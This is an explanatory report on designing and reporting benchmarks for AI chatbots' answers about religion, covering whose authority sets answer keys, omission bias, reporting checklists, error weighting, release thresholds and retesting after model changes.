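The Catholic Church teaches that artificial contraception is wrong, but most American Catholics disagree in surveys. Suppose a user asks what Catholics think about contraception, and a chatbot replies that they think it is wrong. To mark the answer, a tester has to decide whether the Church or its members set the standard. Every benchmark involves a choice like this. The table shows the answer keys that five possible authorities would probably produce.

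| Who decides | Likely answer key | What the choice favours |
|---|---|---|
| A religious authority, such as the Vatican | It is wrong | Official teaching over members' own views |
| Scholars of the tradition | The Church forbids it, though some theologians dissent | The seminaries and churches the scholars come from |
| A sample of adherents | Most see nothing wrong with it | The majority in the country surveyed |
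| Academic experts | The teaching, its history and how many Catholics ignore it | An outsider's description over a believer's |
| The general public | Whatever people have heard about Catholics | Large, familiar religions |

Choosing a standard is much easier when a question specifies an authority, as in "What does the Catechism teach about contraception?" Ordinary users rarely ask questions this way, so test designers who imitate their questions have to choose the standard themselves.

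Chatbots built for one faith also have this problem. Raza Merchant founded hyder.ai, a chatbot based on Shi'i sources, because he thought general-purpose models lacked the context to answer a Shi'i Muslim accurately. For *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, Brown (2026) also interviewed Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion, who thinks such products raise a separate question of authority. A group that trains a model to represent a religion also shapes how users understand that religion.

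A chatbot will naturally do well on a test written by its own developer. TrueCatholic (2026) compared its chatbot, which follows a 2,700-line doctrinal charter, with five general models that had no instructions. Its chatbot scored a perfect 5.00 on all 50 questions, and the company discloses that it also made the benchmark. The scoring also deducts points for neutrality. Before the deduction, four of the general models scored almost the same, from 3.60 to 3.69. Afterwards they ranged from 2.56 to 3.00, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped below Llama 3.3 70B. The order of those four therefore reflects how much they hedge more than how well they know Catholic teaching.

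### The AI Christian Benchmark

The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, wanted to know how chatbots answer the questions that people used to type into Google. For *AI Christian Benchmark* (Graham, 2025), its team put seven such questions to the free versions of seven platforms, with no added context. Three were about who Jesus is, whether he really lived and whether he rose from the dead. The others were about what the gospel means, whether God exists, why there is suffering and whether the Bible is reliable.

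Seven Christian scholars edited the marking guides and graded the answers by hand, from 0 to 100. A score of 65 or more means the answer broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that Catholics, Orthodox Christians and most Protestants share. A score of 80 or more means it also reflects the Coalition's own founding documents and the historic Protestant confessions.

The table gives the overall scores and the results for three of the questions.

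| Platform | Overall | What is the gospel? | Was Jesus a real person? | Did Jesus rise from the dead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 | 76 | 74 | 70 |
| Perplexity | 64 | 63 | 67 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 81 | 49 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 70 | 48 | 55 |
| Grok 4 | 52 | 56 | 52 | 61 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | 67 | 48 | 43 |
| Llama 3.7 | 40 | 52 | 33 | 36 |

No platform reached 65 overall. Graham reports 49 scores for individual questions. Of these, 11 were 65 or higher, and only one, Gemini's 81, was above 80.

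The platforms did best on "What is the gospel?", averaging 66, and no other question averaged much above 57. This is probably because an answer can explain what Christians mean by the gospel without endorsing it, whereas most of the other questions ask whether something is true. On the resurrection, Llama answered that there is limited empirical evidence either way and that belief depends largely on faith. DeepSeek called the resurrection foundational within Christianity and added that many scholars consider it highly probable. Llama's answer doesn't misreport any Christian teaching, but it scored 36, while DeepSeek averaged 70 on the question. The benchmark's scores therefore reflect both how faithfully an answer reports doctrine and how far it treats that doctrine as true.

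Graham's summary makes the second aim fairly explicit. It sorts the platforms into two that guide readers toward Christian faith, three that guide them away and two that take an "all sides" approach. Later slides from the G20 Interfaith Forum class two of the same seven as nudging readers away and three as pluralist. Claude may be the platform that was reclassified, since Graham had described its answers as a thinner version of Gemini's "all sides" approach. If the answers were the same, the classification changed only because someone judged them differently.

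The panel covered a range of subjects, including classics, theology and both Testaments, but a narrower range of churches. One scholar teaches at Reformed Theological Seminary, one is an elder in the Presbyterian Church in America, one directs women's ministry at a Presbyterian church, and a fourth has written a book on what it means to be Protestant. None of the seven biographies mentions a Catholic or Orthodox post. A Catholic answer about the gospel that gave the sacraments a central place could satisfy the Nicene Creed and still have trouble reaching 80, because Protestant documents define that band. Nobody from outside the faith marked the answers to "Was Jesus a real person?", although it is a question for historians.

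This panel is reasonable for an evangelical publisher choosing a chatbot, but the benchmark's name suggests that it applies more broadly. The Gospel Coalition itself lists the small number of questions among the benchmark's main weaknesses.

Graham attributes the differences between platforms to alignment, the training and filtering that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, and says that no other theory accounts for them. But other differences between the platforms could also explain the results. Perplexity searches the web, Llama's answers were about a third as long as the others', and the DeepSeek model was a small version built partly on a model from Alibaba. In the 2026 edition, Graham and Noble found that Chinese models no longer beat American ones on theology.

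Their newer results also show how much scores depend on naming the standard. The models averaged 2.3 out of 5 on ethics when the questions didn't mention Christianity and 3.9 when they did. One question asked whether adultery is wrong if the user's spouse fully agrees to it, and the other version asked whether it is wrong "in Christianity". The models evidently know Christian ethics much better than the lower score suggests, since much of that score reflects the standard they use when nobody specifies one.

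Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, found a similar effect when it scored 20 models on "human flourishing" in general and then by a Christian standard. The leading models lost 10 to 22 points, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report*. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) found that the pattern still held in June, with the steepest drop in the area of faith. Scores might also drop under a Muslim or Buddhist standard, so the drop alone doesn't show that models treat Christianity worse than other religions.

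### The AllFaith Benchmark and the fault of omission

A test can avoid choosing between doctrines by asking only whether religion comes up. Researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, the universities behind CEFE-AI, did this with the AllFaith Benchmark. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate and colleagues define omissive bias as a model's systematic failure to raise a perspective that would be substantively relevant. They built the benchmark in five steps:

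1. Software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from 837,989 public ChatGPT conversations. Language models reduced these to about 1,100, and people chose 205.
2. The team added 138 questions from religious and academic contributors, for a total of 343.
3. A survey company recruited 1,125 US adults, who each rated ten questions. They said how far they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). This produced 11,250 ratings.
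4. The team kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers.
5. Each of 27 models answered every question once, and an LLM judge recorded whether the answer mentioned religion.

The questions are about everyday matters, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity or whether friends may lie to each other. On average, the models mentioned religion in 8.4% of their answers. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives figures by topic.

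| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

In the fourth step, the team chose questions because models left religion out of their answers, which makes the gap look larger than it would be on ordinary questions. Similarly, a tester who kept only the verses that a chatbot had misquoted would find an error rate near 100%. The 8.4% therefore doesn't measure the share of everyday answers that mention religion.

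The first step is also partly circular. The language models had instructions to keep a question only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. A benchmark built from these questions can't establish that leaving religion out is a fault, because the questions were chosen on that assumption.

Selection may also explain a contradiction in the paper. According to the abstract, models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions, such as the meaning of life, than for practical ones, such as grief. Yet on the final 150 questions, grief was among the topics where they mentioned it most. The discussion of abstract questions uses different categories from the final benchmark, so it may refer to the full set of 343 questions. If models mentioned religion when asked about death or meaning, those questions would have had smaller gaps and the team would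 have dropped many of them.

Contributors supplied 41 of the 150 questions, and 26 of these came from Latter-day Saint materials. The other 15 came from Jewish, Protestant and Catholic sources, and none came from Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or Sikh sources. Yet The Christian Post reports that nearly half of requests to ChatGPT about religion concern Islam. Muslims might have suggested other everyday questions where their religion matters, such as whether to take out a mortgage.

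Even the rule that any mention counts leaves room for judgement. When a user felt they had made many mistakes in the past year, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor" if the trouble was serious. The paper treats this answer as having no religious content, although a spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader. The paper also counts meditation as a religious practice, but its instructions to the judge list prayer, repentance and the study of holy texts without mentioning meditation. Testers measuring omission need to settle such cases in advance.

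### When silence may be right

One objection is that a user who asks how to cope with a death has not asked about God, so a suggestion to pray could feel like proselytising. The chatbot would also have to guess which religion to bring up.

The survey doesn't resolve this objection. Its instructions described questions that might arise "between two ordinary people", so the ratings aren't about chatbots. They also record what people expect to hear, which may differ from what they want. Someone can expect a relative to bring up church at a funeral and wish they wouldn't. The average rating was about 3, or "maybe", and more religious people expected more religion.

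One of the benchmark's examples supports the objection. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years and explained the evidence. Wingate and colleagues fault the answer for leaving out creation narratives and the dialogue between science and faith. Many religious readers would consider the answer complete, and a user who wanted a theological discussion could ask for one.

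The researchers have a better argument about advice. Wingate points out that models already encourage users to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to a pastor, rabbi or imam. Users didn't ask to be referred to a therapist either. Leaving clergy off a list of people who might help is a choice about who belongs on it, and adding "or someone from your religious community, if you have one" has little downside.

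The researchers recommend calibration, meaning that a chatbot should notice when religion is relevant without assuming that the user is religious. But the survey doesn't show how often religion is relevant. If 59% of people expect religion in an answer about grief, a chatbot that mentioned it in a random 59% of answers would match the survey and still often mention it to the wrong people. A tester can learn more by asking each question in three versions, in which the user mentions a faith, says they aren't religious, or says nothing about it. It is reasonable to count it as a fault if the chatbot ignores religion in the first version or urges the user to pray in the second. The result for the third is worth reporting, but a pass mark for it would need more justification than AllFaith provides.

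The objection is weaker for a Bible app, because people who open one have already shown an interest in scripture. Leaving out secular help then matters more. One AllFaith question is "How can I get over my depression?", and a scripture chatbot that answered with psalms but never mentioned a doctor would get full marks. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that every finite answer omits something. The result of an omission test therefore always depends on who decides what an answer should include.

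A companion study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), tested 20 models for unequal treatment using 182 paired questions about religious conversion, such as moving from one faith to another and then the reverse. The models generally encouraged people to join Catholicism and were more cautious about leaving it. They did the opposite for atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) adds that Grok had the strongest biases and models from Anthropic and Meta had the weakest.

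This design needs no survey because it compares the two halves of each pair. But it assumes equal treatment is the right standard, which isn't always clear. If one community cuts off members who leave and another doesn't, a chatbot might sensibly warn about leaving the first but not the second. According to the study, researchers still need to work out which asymmetries are appropriate.

### A weighted average of moral views

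AI companies have to choose a standard too, since their models answer moral questions for people of every religion and none. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) contrasts this view with the objections of scholars and believers.

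One difficulty with averaging is deciding how much weight each religion gets. Hindus are about 15% of the world's population, but only 4% of ChatGPT's requests about religion concern Hinduism, so counting people would give Hindu views much more weight than counting requests. Another difficulty is that many religious rules have no meaningful average. Most Muslims eat beef and avoid pork, while many Hindus avoid beef, and a compromise between them would not be the rule of either religion. Altman was talking about morality in general, and an average makes more sense for something like cruelty, which nearly all traditions condemn. An average gives little guidance to someone writing an answer key for a scripture chatbot.

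Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the idea that anyone can extract a set of moral principles from religion, arguing that it overlooks the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways people live their faith. Treating religion as a rule book also favours the scriptural religions, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and distorts faiths that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religion, adds that before European scholars arrived, the people who practised what we call Hinduism and Buddhism did not think of them as clearly bounded traditions.

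Keane's objection matters little when checking quotations, because a line either appears in an edition of the Bhagavad Gita or it doesn't. It matters much more for a question such as "What does Hinduism teach about eating meat?" Many Hindus follow the custom of their family, caste or region, and an answer key drawn from one text would count an accurate description of their practice as wrong. A tester can narrow the question to a named text or community. For questions about practice, it is probably better to ask members of that community than specialists in the text.

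Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that AI mixes traditions until it makes sense of none of them. Anthropic says it doesn't want to align its models with one tradition and wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". Claude's answers avoid the blending that worries Carozza only if they keep those viewpoints separate.

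It also conflicts with what the AI Christian Benchmark rewards. The Gospel Coalition's *My Manifesto on AI and Religion* calls for "principled pluralism", which Graham and Noble describe as guaranteeing each tradition the chance to present its core beliefs accurately and in depth. In practice, a model would answer a question about a religion from within that religion and then offer other perspectives. This works well for "What is the gospel?", but it is less clear how to apply it to "Who is Jesus?", because Muslims revere Jesus as a prophet and have their own answer. GPT-4o's reply to that question gave Christian, Islamic, historical and Jewish views. An answer key that rewards coverage of the main positions would favour this reply, but The Gospel Coalition uses it to illustrate the "all sides" problem.

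### Believers who do not want a machine to teach

Some believers reject such tools however accurate they become. In *the torah was given to humans not ai* (etz hi, 2026), a Jewish writer objects to Sefaria's chatbot partly because of how AI companies obtain books. She adds that even if a model had no ethical problems, she would still want to learn Torah from a person.

Her argument rests on a story in the Talmud. When Moses goes up to receive the Torah, the angels object to God giving it to humans. Moses asks them whether they were slaves in Egypt, whether they work and so need a day of rest, and whether they have parents to honour. The Torah is for those who can be tempted and can choose. In her view, a language model, like the angels, lacks a body and free will, so she wants a teacher who is responsible "for and to the Torah".

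Measuring accuracy can't resolve this objection, because it concerns who is speaking, not what they say. She doesn't reject every use, though, and would leave questions about technology for disabled readers to the people who need it. Other objections depend more on what the tool is for. A writer for Christian Daily International, responding to Anthropic's consultations with religious leaders, warns against outsourcing our thinking to machines. This warning applies more to a chatbot that gives rulings than to one that finds a verse.

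Clergy in general do not necessarily share these views. Research by Barna, an American polling firm, found that US pastors are overwhelmingly concerned that AI could misinterpret the Bible, but Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* reports that most don't want it to avoid difficult theological questions altogether. Sikhs took their complaint about Sikh GPT to the Akal Takht, which has authority over whether such tools are acceptable as well as whether they are accurate. A developer who wants a community's approval should ask about both, since a good test result only shows that the tool is accurate.

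### The same choices in political and ethical tests

Tests of political answers also need a reference group. Wingate and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models' opinions on US policy were closest to those of younger, college-educated, liberal Americans. Comparing models with survey groups doesn't show which group a model ought to resemble. The AllFaith survey has the same limit, and both surveys describe only Americans. Wingate and colleagues also cite a study that extended the comparison to other countries.

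Neutrality is no easier to define in politics. In a 2026 study that Wingate and colleagues also cite, Buyl and colleagues compared 19 models, found that the models' ideology varied with the part of the world they came from, and concluded that "maximal neutrality" may be impossible to achieve. A tester who marks down a political answer for taking a side, or a religious answer for refusing to take one, is applying a view about what a chatbot is for.

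Most tests of political and social bias look for something present in the answer, such as a partisan leaning or a stereotype. Wingate and colleagues argue that these tests miss perspectives the answer leaves out. Their method could also be applied to politics, but its main weakness would remain. To test answers about rent control, someone would have to decide whether omitting the socialist case is a fault, and whether omitting the libertarian case is an equal one. A survey could show which arguments people expect to hear, though it would probably favour familiar ones.

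Naming the standard should help in politics as it did with Christian ethics. People disagree about whether a wealth tax is fair, but a tester can check whether a model accurately reports what a party's manifesto says about one. Broader movements are harder to test because no body can define conservatism the way the Vatican defines Catholic teaching. A tester who asks what conservatives believe has to rely more on samples of supporters and has to decide who counts as one.

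## Reporting the results and testing again after changes

A test result applies only to the chatbot version tested and to the reference text and answer key used to mark it. YouVersion's misquotation figures came without those details, so they are hard to use. Medical researchers have had the same problem with studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), by the CHART Collaborative, cites a review of 137 such studies. Most gave too little information to identify the model, and fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts.

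### What a report should contain

CHART is a checklist of 12 items, divided into 39 subitems. Researchers who follow it report the model's exact version, whether they used an app or a programming interface, the prompts, and the date, city and country of the queries. They also publish every answer, define what counts as a correct one, and describe the graders, including whether they knew which chatbot they were marking.

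Nearly all of this applies to scripture tests, but testers also have to name the edition, the normalisation rules, the corpus, and the church or school behind each answer key. If an LLM judge did some of the marking, they should follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, and name the judge model, show an example of its prompt, and report how well it agreed with another grader or explain why they didn't check.

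Here is a short report on an invented Bible chatbot. All the numbers are invented too.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Lectern 2.3, web version, signed out, new chat for each question |
| Model | Model M, version of 14 October 2026 |
| Date and place | 16–18 November 2026, Leeds, United Kingdom |
| System prompt | Version 41, printed in full in an appendix |
| Corpus | KJV, NIV (2011), Catholic Catechism, Westminster Confession |
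| Reference text | Dated files of the KJV and NIV; the script ignores punctuation, and capitals except in "LORD" |
| Questions | 450 that invite a quotation, 100 on the teaching of a named church, 100 with a false premise; all new and unpublished |
| Answer key | Catechism for Catholic teaching, Westminster Confession for Presbyterian |
| Graders | Script for wording and verse numbers; two Catholic and two Presbyterian experts for the rest (kappa within each pair at least 0.74); no LLM judge |

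Of the 450 answers in the first group, 400 quoted scripture. The next table shows how many answers had at least one error of each kind. The upper limits are one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limits, as in the earlier calculation of sample sizes. The developer set the release limits before the test.

| Error | Answers | Rate | Upper limit | Release limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | 1 of 400 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 1% | Fail |
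| Altered quotation, meaning changed | 3 of 400 | 0.75% | 1.9% | 2% | Pass |
| Altered quotation, meaning kept | 12 of 400 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6% | Pass |
| Wrong verse number | 10 of 400 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5% | Pass |
| Missing verse number | 30 of 400 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 15% | Pass |
| Passage irrelevant to the question (random sample) | 8 of 200 | 4.0% | 7.1% | 10% | Pass |
| Teaching credited to the wrong church | 4 of 100 | 4.0% | 8.9% | 10% | Pass |
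| False premise accepted | 2 of 100 | 2.0% | 6.2% | 10% | Pass |
| Declined a question it could answer | 9 of 450 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 5% | Pass |

Lectern fails because it invented one verse; the 30 missing verse numbers alone would not have made it fail. The report should print the invented verse and the question that produced it so that the developer can look for the cause.

### One score or several

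A single combined score helps a developer rank twenty versions of a prompt. It also helps a church choosing between two apps, which may not want to read nine rows for each. Combining errors also forces the tester to state how much worse one kind of error is than another.

Translation researchers do this with weights. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had experts mark 60 machine translations of Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Each minor error cost 1 point, each major error 5 and each critical error 25:

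score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / words in the passage

A translation needed a score of 87 to pass. In a 214-word passage, one critical error lowers the score by 11.7 points, so an otherwise perfect translation scores 88.3 and passes. Of the 60 translations, 48 passed, including nine that contained a critical error. The researchers therefore also reported results using a stricter rule that any translation with a critical error fails. They recommend this rule for readers who can't check the Greek, and most users of scripture chatbots are in a similar position.

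The averages in that study also hid failures. Translations of ten passages from Galen's book on drugs averaged 79.9, but eight of the passages averaged 91.4. The other two, full of rare ingredients, failed badly, and ChatGPT scored 0 on one of them. A scripture chatbot could likewise do well on famous verses and badly on rare ones, so the tester should report the two groups separately.

The weights are a matter of choice. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) uses a Japanese industry scheme in which a critical error counts as much as ten major ones, whereas Zainaldin and colleagues count it as five. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) dropped the critical level because its researchers thought the line between major and critical would be highly subjective.

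Suppose one chatbot invents a verse and another leaves out ten verse numbers, at 1 penalty point each. The chatbot that invented the verse scores better if the tester calls that a major error (5 points) and worse if the tester calls it critical (25 points). Even at 25 points, an invented verse adds less to the penalty than 30 missing numbers. Lectern's developer could therefore improve the chatbot's score more by supplying the missing numbers than by stopping the fabrication, and the numbers are probably easier to fix.

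The tester can therefore use a combined score to rank versions that have already met a separate limit for each grave error, but should publish the weights and the separate rates with the score.

### Setting a release threshold

The limits should depend on how an error affects readers and whether they can correct it. A reader who gets a genuine verse without its number can find the number by searching for the words, but one who gets an invented verse may repeat it in a sermon without suspecting a problem. A disclaimer like Sikh GPT's doesn't help that second reader, so it doesn't justify relaxing the limit.

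The number of users matters too. If an app gives 50,000 answers with quotations a month, a fabrication rate of 1% means 500 answers with invented verses, and a rate of 0.1% means 50. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 answers with no fabrications. A script can check that many, but it would cost far too much to test that many answers for errors that only an expert can judge. This is one reason the lower rows of Lectern's table have looser limits, and testers should disclose it in their report.

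If a single invented verse blocks the release, the test gets harder to pass as it gets larger. A chatbot that fabricates in 0.1% of answers would fail a test of 400 answers about 33% of the time and a test of 3,000 about 95% of the time. A developer who wanted to pass would therefore run a small test. A limit on the upper bound instead encourages larger tests. If Lectern's true rate is 0.25%, it has a 37% chance of meeting its 1% limit with 400 answers and an 89% chance with 1,000.

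The developer has to choose the number of questions in advance. With 73 more answers without errors, Lectern's upper limit would fall just below 1%. But a developer who keeps adding questions until the chatbot passes will eventually pass a bad chatbot, and the 95% confidence level will no longer hold. The developer should instead repair the fault and test again with new questions.

### Testing again after a change

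A chatbot can change when its developer replaces the model, edits the system prompt, adds books to the corpus or adjusts the search. It can also change when the developer has done nothing. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice on vitamin D, notes that the same chatbot name may refer to different underlying models over time. Developers should request a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and run the tests both on a schedule and after their own changes.

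Sefaria keeps its test questions, prompts and scorers in the same codebase as its chatbot. A scorer is a small program that grades one quality, such as whether the links work. Colleagues review each scorer as they would any other code, and the version history stores it alongside the chatbot change that made it necessary. Anyone on the team can later see which tests a given version had to pass. Each scorer has its own threshold, but the team can set a different one for a particular case, so it can require a perfect result on a question about self-harm, for example, while tolerating an occasional miss elsewhere.

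The team keeps adding failures from real use to the test set, so the set's pass rate is a poor guide to trends. Developers can use this set to check whether old faults have returned, but they need a second set that stays the same to tell whether the chatbot is getting better.

According to Sefaria's *Learn about the technology and guardrails of our library chatbot*, staff can also change the chatbot's guiding prompts in real time, without new code. This helps when an answer is doing harm, but a hurried edit can break something else. One added instruction greatly changed how Ansari behaved under pressure, so even a small prompt edit is a reason to run the whole test suite.

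When comparing two versions, the tester should look at individual questions as well as totals. Suppose the old version answers 450 of 500 questions correctly and the new one answers 440. The individual answers can give evidence that even this small drop, from 90% to 88%, is more than noise. If 15 answers went from right to wrong and only five from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven (in either direction) would occur only about 4% of the time between equally good versions. The developer can also examine the 15 broken answers to look for the cause.

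The grader can change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that upgrading a judge to a newer version of the same model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Another risk is losing access to the judge, which happened to the researchers with one model halfway through the study. They recommend re-marking a fixed set of essays on a schedule, and re-marking only 20 essays detected four of the five shifts in their study. Testers of a scripture chatbot can do the same with stored answers. If a chatbot's score rises from 88 to 93 when the judge changes, but the new judge gives the old answers 92, only one point of the gain comes from the chatbot.

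### Ansari's changes of model

A published result can go out of date quickly when a chatbot keeps changing, as Ansari has. Its first version, from around October 2023, had no retrieval. Kadous and colleagues built the early versions on GPT models, then moved to Claude for the third generation, to Gemini 3.1 Pro after that, and later to Gemini 3.5 Flash. A result for "Ansari" without a date could refer to any of these versions.

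Kadous and colleagues stopped using Claude because it reasoned less well on IslamicLegalBench, although it answered slightly more questions correctly (66.9%) than Gemini 3.1 Pro (64.5%). A developer who looked only at the overall score would have kept Claude. Kadous and colleagues gave more weight to reasoning and to the handling of false premises, which is reasonable for a product that answers legal questions.

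They moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash because it was faster, cheaper and better at combining retrieved passages into a coherent answer. The published legal results come from the Gemini 3.1 Pro version, so they don't describe the model most users now get. Gemini 3.1 Pro remains available as a fallback. Any assistant with a fallback needs tests of both models, because users can't tell which one wrote the answer.

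### What user feedback misses

About 84% of Ansari's users say they are satisfied. Kadous and colleagues also reviewed 1,914 pieces of feedback, of which 85.5% were positive and 11.8% negative. They classed the remaining 2.7% as serious and reported 28 such cases, but 2.7% of 1,914 is about 52, so one of these figures must be wrong or refer to a different total. The most common complaints were that Ansari got stuck in loops, gave plainly incorrect answers or didn't answer the question. It also gave some users the previous year's dates for Ramadan.

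Feedback is a good way to find such faults, because anyone can see a loop, and a wrong date for Ramadan soon becomes obvious. An altered verse is much harder to notice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain an altered verse, one reader in 20 notices, and one in five of those reports it. The developer then receives one complaint. Complaints about Ansari inventing verses are not common, but this is only weak evidence that it hardly ever does so.

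Users may prefer answers with citations even when the citations are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared two answers by models with web search. In a sample of about 800 conversations, winning the vote was associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) as with citations that supported the claim (0.285). People also preferred longer answers and answers with more sources. These are correlations, and the questions were not limited to scripture, but the results suggest that many voters noticed citations without opening them. A verse number after an invented line could raise a chatbot's rating in the same way.

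User satisfaction still belongs in a report, under its own heading, because it measures whether people find the chatbot helpful. A chatbot that quotes perfectly but never answers the question would be of little use.

### The same questions from two countries

*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, from July 2026, suggests a reason to report the city and country of each query, as CHART requests. The researchers wrote 50 questions about Islam, in ten sets of five, and had people in the United Kingdom and Australia put them to chatbots. The answers from the two countries generally agreed in substance but differed in wording, in the completeness of their citations and in the sources they offered as evidence. In a separate example, the same question about faith (*imaan*) brought up mostly recognised Islamic websites and hadith collections on one phone, and a mixture that included social media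 and discussion forums on another.

The study can't show that the country caused the differences. The researchers based their conclusions on only five of the ten sets, or 25 questions, because the others lacked complete responses, and one of those five also appears to be incomplete on the British side. Participants chose their own chatbots and subscriptions, so an Australian using Claude might be compared with a Briton using ChatGPT. Australians may also have asked for more detail, which the researchers suggest as a reason for the longer Australian answers on ablution. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and it has no repeated runs within one country to show how much answers vary when the country stays the same.

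A better experiment would use one chatbot, new accounts and identical settings in both places. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*, a health study with a similar weakness, recommends repeating each question and sending the queries at the same time or in random order. The tester could then compare the sources cited within each city and between the two. If two runs in London share 60% of their sources on average, and a run in London shares 58% with one in Sydney, the country makes little difference. If the second figure is 30%, users in the two cities are getting different evidence, and the tester can learn little about citations in one city by testing only in the other.
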